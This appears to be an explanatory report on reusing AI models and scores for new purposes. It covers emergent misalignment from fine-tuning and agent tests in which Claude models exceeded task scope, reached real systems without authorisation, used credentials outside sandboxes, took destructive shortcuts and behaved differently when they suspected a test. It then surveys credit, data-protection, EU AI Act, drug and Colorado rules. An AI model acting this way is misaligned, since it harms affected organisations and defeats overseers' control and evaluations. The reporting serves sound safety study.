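In a paper first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. A Japanese press summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能*, gives the main results. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice in reply to other questions.

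Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to Nature Asia. Later researchers produced it with medical, financial and extreme-sports data instead of code, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless data made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it volunteer harmful things in response to innocent questions. The first problem is the main concern for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records. The second could matter to a software firm that trains a model on its old code without removing the security flaws, though real archives would also contain plenty of good code.

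The 20% rate applies to one particular set of questions, so users chatting about recipes would not necessarily see a similar rate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

### Why a narrow fault might spread

Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, but they say it is unclear how it spreads. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda offer a more specific explanation in a 2026 conference paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. According to a summary on the blog Intelligibberish (*Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil*, 2026), a broadly misaligned model fitted the training examples better than one that misbehaved only on the narrow task, and its behaviour was more robust when the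 researchers disturbed it.

One possible explanation is that "behave badly" is a simpler rule for a model to learn from insecure code than "behave badly when writing code and well otherwise". If the training data contain only bad code, training does not push the model to learn the exception.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours another explanation, that the training activates a character the model already had. A language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them careless or malicious. If training on insecure code strengthens one of these characters, the model will also answer other questions as that character would. This fits well with the first explanation, because a character that already exists is easy to learn.

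Studies of the models' internal activity provide some evidence for this. Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns in models that had been fine-tuned separately, and could use a pattern from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature, and suggests that some of the misalignment may reflect quirks of the training data and the tests.

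### Replications and repairs

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, but not reliably. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a 2026 attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to produce it in 12 models with public weights. Only two, both among the largest, became misaligned consistently across training runs with different random settings. In a 2025 study by Dickson, well under 1% of answers were misaligned, although that was about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

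*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models with public weights on eight kinds of bad behaviour. Their susceptibility spanned almost the full scale. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, but among the other models, newer ones were not consistently more resistant. All eight also became less coherent. Two lost more than five percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of the apparent misalignment in those two may have been incompetence.

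*An Emergent Mirage* found that a small number of good examples appeared to erase the misalignment almost at once, and that response lengths in the training data explained much of this recovery. After the researchers removed the differences in length but kept the content, further training could make the models misaligned, aligned and misaligned again.

Other repairs have also been only partly effective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study of three methods that developers use. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it remained and appeared only in certain contexts, sometimes in response to innocent prompts. Stopping the training early removed the problem in one model but only hid it in another.

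Emergent misalignment occurs in some fine-tuned models but is not a general result of fine-tuning. A customer can't tell from the published studies whether it will occur with their own model and data, particularly if nobody has studied that model. A customer who tries to repair a model also has to test it in more situations than the few where the fault first appeared.

### From refusing to acting

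Using a model as an agent changes what it can do without changing its weights. *Behavior Beyond Text* tested the effect by posing each harmful request in three versions, one as a plain chat message and two with tools available. The models refused 44–76% of the chat versions but often failed to refuse the same requests when they had tools. This happened in all five model families studied.

The researchers also examined a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in chat. The same pattern partly influenced the models' decisions about tools. The models' training to refuse had therefore carried over to some extent, but not enough to make their chat results a good guide to their tool use.

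*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong thing to carry over from chat to agents. A model can learn to recognise a harmful chat answer by its content, but whether an action is harmful often depends on whether the user had the authority to order it and gave that authority to the agent. An instruction to delete last year's customer records reads the same whether it comes from the manager responsible for them or from someone with no right to delete them. The paper concludes that developers cannot train this kind of safety into a model, and that companies have to enforce it from outside by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

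A model that refuses more can also be a worse agent without being safer. An agent that did nothing would never cause harm, so a test has to count useful work as well. *AgentBoundary* (2026) uses 2,787 families of related tasks to measure how often an agent completes permitted work and how often it avoids hidden harm. No system in the study was consistently good at both, but the two goals do not always conflict. Adding a component that checked the agent's reasoning increased the permitted work it completed in all ten combinations of model and software, and in eight of them the agent avoided hidden harm at least as well as before.

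### Claude Mythos 5 in chat and as an agent

The two kinds of evidence can look quite different for one model, as they do for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 responded much like earlier Claude models to prompts about forbidden uses, users' wellbeing and bias, and very rarely refused harmless requests. It did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its chat app, claude.ai.

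That repair covers only one use. A company that builds a product on the same model writes its own instructions in place of Anthropic's, so its product lacks the repair unless the company adds something similar.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 as an agent and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard test of hacking skill. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

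Customers would not have seen that rate, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The task was also to break into something, so the test differed from an ordinary chat in both its subject and its use of tools. Still, the chat results gave little reason to expect such behaviour.

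Four other incidents show how much can depend on an agent's surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which an outside partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same attacks would have been acceptable in the simulation the models had been told they were in. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts presumably gave a model no opportunity to do the same, so the rate can't be taken as four in 481 million.

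### Improvements in later models

Agents now behave much better on some measures. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models operating a computer took shortcuts they had been told not to take. The rate was 3.8% for Mythos Preview, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same website's *Overview* reports that destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier.

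Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but also its riskiest, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it misbehaves. Expected harm is the rate of bad actions times the average damage each one does. A fall from 25% to 0.8% divides the rate by about 31, so the average bad action would have to do about 31 times as much damage to cancel the improvement. That is conceivable if companies also give the better agent access to more important systems.

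Sandbox tests show a similar fall between two later models. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened some sandboxes and checked whether models used anything outside them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

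*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes the method, which gives models routine tasks and places something useful just outside a faulty sandbox. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, the test has more than 1,700 scenarios and distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. The article reports use without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These rates are lower than the 39% and 3.1%, presumably because they exclude uses that the agent could reasonably have thought were allowed.

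The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. Whether that counts as good behaviour depends on the use. For a company that uses a sandbox to keep an agent away from test data, a look outside may be harmless if it has no further consequences. A hospital that keeps patient records outside the sandbox would consider the look itself a breach.

These results are some evidence against the claim that developers cannot train action safety into a model. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, so the improvement probably came from the models themselves. Anthropic is not sure of the cause, but thinks that training tasks with clear boundaries may have helped. But instructions that described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut reaching outside the sandbox by 68–96%.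 This supports the paper's point that authority depends on facts about the deployment. Training can evidently make an agent more careful, but it can't supply those facts, so the model has to get them from somewhere else.

The rate of unwanted actions in a test full of temptations also doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work. In monitored use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a goal of the model's own. But a completion is only one response from the model, and a long agent task may need hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would contain an unwanted action if the actions were spread evenly, and fewer if they came in clusters.

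*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that models now often suspect they are being tested, and that this suspicion appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

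### Revalidating alignment for a new use

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment that appears only in some contexts as a separate risk, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A developer can't test every context in advance, so whoever creates a new one has to do much of the testing.

Revalidating a fine-tuned model means comparing it with the original on the same questions and with the same standing instructions, as Qi and colleagues did. The questions should include harmful requests, to see whether refusals have weakened, and innocent ones on unrelated subjects, to look for emergent misalignment. Some should resemble the training data, because misbehaviour that seems to have been repaired can reappear in contexts like those the model was trained on. The tester should also measure general ability, so as not to mistake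 incoherent answers for misalignment. If the customer trained the model against a particular safety test, the final check should use a different one, because a test, like a toxicity score, becomes a poor guide once developers train a model to do well on it.

Testers should give an agent the tools, permissions and instructions it will have at work, but run it on a copy of the system where its mistakes can do no damage. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* separates three things to record: unsafe advice, unsafe actions that are attempted but blocked, and unsafe actions that take effect. If an agent often attempts forbidden actions, its safety depends on the controls that block them, and a customer with weaker controls would see more of those actions take effect. The test should also include enough permitted work to show whether the agent is still useful,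 as *AgentBoundary* does.

The number of trials needed depends on how much damage one failure could do, as with Utah's AI prescriptions. About 3,000 realistic tasks without a harmful action would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, and that much testing is feasible for an agent that sorts email. No practical number of trials would be enough for an agent that could wipe a company's backups. It is better to withhold permission to delete backups, or to require a person to approve each deletion.

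As with audits of hiring models, a passing result applies only to the version and set-up tested. Further fine-tuning or a new tool can change the result, and access to more sensitive data increases the potential harm even if the agent behaves as before. Pre-deployment tests also need checking against records of real use, since tests with simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared with medical chatbots.

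## Rules that tie a score or a model to a purpose

The law seldom requires anyone to test a score or a model before reusing it, though a careful user does. The main rules on reuse differ most in whether anyone has to show that the score or model works for the new purpose.

| Rule | What it forbids | Who must act | Evidence required for the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit reporting law | Getting a credit report for a purpose not on a list | Credit bureaus and their customers | None |
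| EU data protection law | Reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose | Whoever decides how to use the data | None directly |
| EU AI Act | Some social scoring, and high-risk uses without set checks | Providers, including companies that change a system's purpose | Yes for high-risk uses, but not yet in force |
| US drug law | Promoting a product for an unapproved use | Manufacturers | Yes to market it, no to prescribe it |
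| Developers' usage policies | Whatever the developer chooses | Customers | Usually none |

### Permissible purposes in American credit law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows a credit bureau to supply a report only for a "permissible purpose". The main ones are:

- granting, reviewing or collecting credit
- hiring, promoting or keeping an employee
- underwriting insurance
- deciding on a licence or government benefit, if the law requires the agency to consider the applicant's finances
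- any other "legitimate business need" in a transaction the consumer started, such as applying for a flat
- anything the consumer agrees to in writing

The act therefore permits most of the off-label uses that critics complain about, so states had to pass their own bans on credit checks in hiring and insurance. Nobody has to show that a report predicts anything in the new use. Bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate, but that duty covers only the facts in the file. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to get a report, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

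Under Regulation B, which implements the federal law against discrimination in lending, a US lender may use age as a predictor in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound. The lender or its supplier must build the system to judge creditworthiness, validate it, and revalidate it from time to time. The credit reporting act has no equivalent rule for employers or landlords who use the same records.

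The Fair Credit Reporting Act's list of permissible purposes blocks some uses. The FTC ordered the credit bureau TransUnion to stop selling marketers lists of people drawn from its credit files, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2001. But the act's list would not have helped Mary Louis, whom a landlord near Boston refused because of her SafeRent Score. She had applied for the apartment, so the landlord had a permissible purpose. A win for the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case would extend the act's duties to some hiring scores, but would not add a duty to prove that those scores predict good work.

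### Purpose limitation and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to specify their purposes when they collect personal data and bars them from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. To judge compatibility, an organisation has to consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Consent or a specific law can permit an incompatible use.

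Suppose a bank wanted to give its customers' payment records to an employer. The bank would probably fail the test because the link between repaying a loan and doing a job is weak, customers would not expect the transfer, and they could lose work as a result. The bank could ask for consent, but European regulators doubt that job applicants are free to refuse.

A company can largely avoid the compatibility test by stating a broad purpose when it collects the data. A credit bureau that tells people it collects data for lenders, landlords and phone companies doesn't need the test to serve landlords, though it still needs a legal basis. The test also depends more on people's expectations and the consequences for them than on accuracy, so it doesn't reliably screen out useless scores or let accurate ones through.

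A German provision of 2018 came closer to requiring revalidation. It let companies use a score about a person's future behaviour in contract decisions only if the data behind it were demonstrably relevant to predicting that behaviour. A German court seriously doubted that EU law permitted the provision, and said so when it referred a case to the European Court of Justice.

That case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would be properly accountable for the result,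 because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

A bureau in this position needs the person's explicit consent, a law that allows the scoring, or a contract that makes it necessary. Where it relies on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Louis would have a strong case under this ruling, because the management company told her that it could not override her score. She could have asked for someone to consider her 16 years of rent payments. The ruling would be harder to apply to a landlord who weighed the score alongside references, because the court did not define what counts as drawing strongly on a score. The ruling also applies whether or not the use is off-label, so it does more to limit reliance on scores than to keep them from being used for new purposes.

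### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

One provision of the AI Act comes close to banning score creep. It forbids AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

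The reach of the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is uncertain. The act's preamble protects lawful assessments made for a specific purpose, so lenders can keep scoring borrowers. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example of banned scoring in which a life insurer uses unrelated spending data from a bank to refuse customers or charge them more. An employer who fed bank data into a hiring score would also risk breaking the ban.

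Most of the act depends instead on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. A system counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The list doesn't include home and car insurance or tenant screening, though a tenant-screening score like SafeRent's might count as an assessment of creditworthiness.

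General-purpose models would escape this scheme if only the developer's intentions counted, so the act transfers responsibility to a company that changes the purpose. If a software firm sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system. It must then manage the risks, document the system, and show that it is accurate enough for ranking applicants, which amounts to revalidation. The rule is less clear when a recruiter pastes ten résumés into an ordinary chat window. She has put the chatbot to a high-risk use, but a court might not agree that she has changed the system's purpose.

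The new provider needs information that only the original provider has. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) spelled out what the original provider must give it: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms, and a company that ignores that sentence will have less help validating the system.

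A separate paragraph partly closes this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI model inside it to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

Little of this applies yet. The July regulation postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. The rule that turns a company into a provider is also postponed. The bans are in force, and so are the duties of general-purpose model developers, who must tell companies that build on their models what the models can do and which uses are allowed. Until December 2027, the main legal limits on an EU employer who ranks applicants with a chatbot are data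 protection and discrimination law.

A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems meant for this and to any other system, including a general-purpose model, from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material because the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A developer can therefore break the law through a use it never intended. The act does not treat off-label use in hiring or lending this way.

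### Off-label medicines and medical AI

American drug law restricts manufacturers much more than doctors. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, and *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (Lopez-Martinez, 2024) reports that up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label. Manufacturers may market a drug only for its approved uses. In 2004 Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million over its promotion of Neurontin, an anti-seizure drug, for migraine, bipolar disorder and other unapproved uses.

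Doctors have used this freedom with mixed results. David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated in 2006 that 73% of off-label use of common drugs in the United States had little or no scientific support. A 2016 study by Tewodros Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. The rate of adverse events was 19.7 per 10,000 patient-months for off-label prescriptions and 12.5 for approved uses, but off-label uses backed by strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. Part of the difference could arise because doctors may try unproven drugs on patients who are harder to treat. Still, the study suggests that the danger comes from weak evidence rather than from off-label use itself.

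Under a promotion rule like this one, the maker of the hospital cost score could have sold it as a predictor of costs, but would have had to test it against illness before marketing it as a way to find the sickest patients. That test would have revealed the racial bias. Credit bureaus would likewise have needed evidence before telling employers that a credit report reveals character.

Off-label prescribing also relies on trusting the doctor, who has a licence, owes a duty to the patient, and can stop a treatment that isn't working. That trust is harder to extend to people who use scores and models. An employer, for example, owes a rejected applicant much less and never finds out how that person would have done the job.

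The FDA regulates medical AI as a device, so a version of the same regime applies. In a paper on medical imaging, Whitney et al. explain that approval covers a particular task and a particular population. A radiologist may still use a tool on other patients, such as a child when the tool was approved for adults. Whitney et al. consider this medically and ethically risky, but warn that banning it completely would lose some of the benefits. They want developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to share responsibility for setting the limits.

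Rules that tie a model to a purpose fit general chatbots badly, because developers mostly don't market them for any one medical task. Chatbots also suggest off-label uses of drugs. Lopez-Martinez asked Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet 14,300 questions about 35 medicines with known off-label uses. His software found off-label uses in 15.4% of the answers, or about 16% after correcting for the software's own error rates. A company representative who made the same suggestions could be breaking the law, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that repeats what it learned from the internet is promoting anything.

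### Model cards and usage policies

Developers also write their own limits. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document giving a model's intended uses, uses outside its scope, and test results for different groups of people. One of their two examples was a card for Perspective, the toxicity score. It stated that Perspective was not intended for fully automated moderation or for judging individuals. AI developers nevertheless used the score to delete training documents automatically, and the card included no means of stopping them.

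Usage policies are stronger because customers agree to them. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing, credit, insurance and medicine. It also barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Anthropic's September 2025 policy classed similar areas as high-risk and required customers to have a qualified person review the output and to disclose the use of AI. These requirements covered only products that consumers use directly, so a ranking of job applicants that only recruiters see might fall outside them. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids unlawful discrimination in employment, credit and housing, but does not forbid using the models for decisions in those areas.

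These terms let an employer rank applicants with a chatbot if a person checks the result, but they don't require evidence that the ranking predicts anything. The doctors who reviewed the hospital cost score corrected little of its bias, so a reviewer is a poor substitute for such evidence.

Developers have enforced their policies against some off-label uses. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended a start-up that had used its models to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a candidate for president, because its rules forbade political campaigning. But the published enforcement reports from OpenAI and Anthropic deal mainly with hacking, fraud and propaganda. An employer who skips the human review is much harder to catch. The developer may see the résumés and the ratings, but it cannot see whether anyone read them before the rejections went out. When customers run a model on their own computers,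 the developer cannot see how they use it.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado has passed a law that uses the developer's statement of purpose, after abandoning a more ambitious one. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. They argued that the law violated free speech by making developers build the state's views on diversity into their products.

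On 27 April a federal court halted enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law until it could rule on xAI's upcoming request for an injunction. Colorado's attorney general had joined in asking for the pause because legislators were expected to rewrite the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the earlier requirements for risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. From 1 January 2027, developers who sell a system for consequential decisions must tell customers its intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, and known limitations. The word "known" weakens this requirement, because a developer who never tests a system on older applicants has no known problems with that group to report.

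The statement of purpose also affects who is liable for discrimination. A developer can be liable only if the customer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. For any other use, the customer is responsible for its own conduct. Because marketing counts, a developer that markets a tool for hiring can't avoid liability by prohibiting that use in its terms. This resembles the rule on promoting drugs, except that a Colorado developer may promote any use without evidence that the system works for it.

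General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for use in consequential decisions, and if their usage policy prohibits using their output in such decisions. A policy that allows this use after human review, as OpenAI's did in 2025, might not meet the second condition. The exemption probably doesn't protect an employer who sets up a chatbot to rank applicants, because the employer would have configured it for a consequential decision.

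Under this law, a landlord who rejected someone like Louis would have to explain within 30 days what part the score played. She could then correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and ask for a review by a trained person who would have to consider relevant evidence, such as her references, and could override the decision. But the landlord would have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and she could not sue under the new law if the landlord refused. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature funded less than half of one extra employee to do so.

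The litigation could still delay enforcement. Baker McKenzie says the court's timetable is tied to rules under the old law "or any successor legislation", and LawFuel reports that the pause covers the new law too. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of xAI's claims may no longer matter. As of 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

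California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover fewer systems, mainly those that decide without real human involvement. They still give businesses an incentive to revalidate their systems. A business must normally let people opt out or appeal to a human, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that this requirement does not apply to a system used only to assess how well someone would perform in a job or course, provided that the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

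### The case against strict limits

A label can fall behind the evidence. Lopez-Martinez notes that a company may never seek approval for a well-supported use of an old drug, because the tests are expensive and a cheap generic won't earn the money back. His software flagged citalopram, an antidepressant, as off-label for panic disorder. Doctors commonly prescribe similar drugs for that condition, so a chatbot that kept strictly to the label would withhold useful information. Scores have the same problem when the people who would benefit from testing a new use can't pay for it. MELD began as a score for a different procedure, and a rule against any use beyond the original one would have kept it out of the transplant system.

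When a rule forbids one tool, people still have to make the decision some other way. Employers who could no longer use credit reports asked for more degrees and experience, and a judge without a risk score has to guess who will reoffend.

The rules can also be expensive or poorly targeted. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that Colorado published no estimate of what compliance would cost. Its best argument is about a draft rule under which the state would presume that a system influenced a decision if someone reviewed the system's output and the decision agreed with it. But suppose a system and an independent reviewer each judge 90% of applicants correctly and make unrelated mistakes. They would agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if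 the reviewer never looked at the output. The draft does let a company rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer examined the evidence independently.

The Chamber's objection to naming every data source is less persuasive. It wants companies to disclose only the categories of their sources, because tracing each one by name may be impossible. That would save work, but an applicant whose file lists someone else's debt needs to know which bureau to write to.

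The hardest problem is writing a label for a general model. A drug has a few approved uses, but a language model has more uses than anyone could test, so a list of approved uses would rule out nearly everything people do with it. A list of forbidden subjects is too crude, because "employment" includes both correcting the spelling in a job advert and deciding who gets the job.

Colorado tries to regulate tools by function. It covers scores, rankings and recommendations that affect a decision, but exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. This is more workable than a ban by subject, and it leaves most harmless uses unregulated. But Nghiem and colleagues found that the tone of a model's résumé summaries could change with the applicant's name even when the facts stayed the same. An employer who read only the summaries could be relying on the model's judgment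 without seeing a score.
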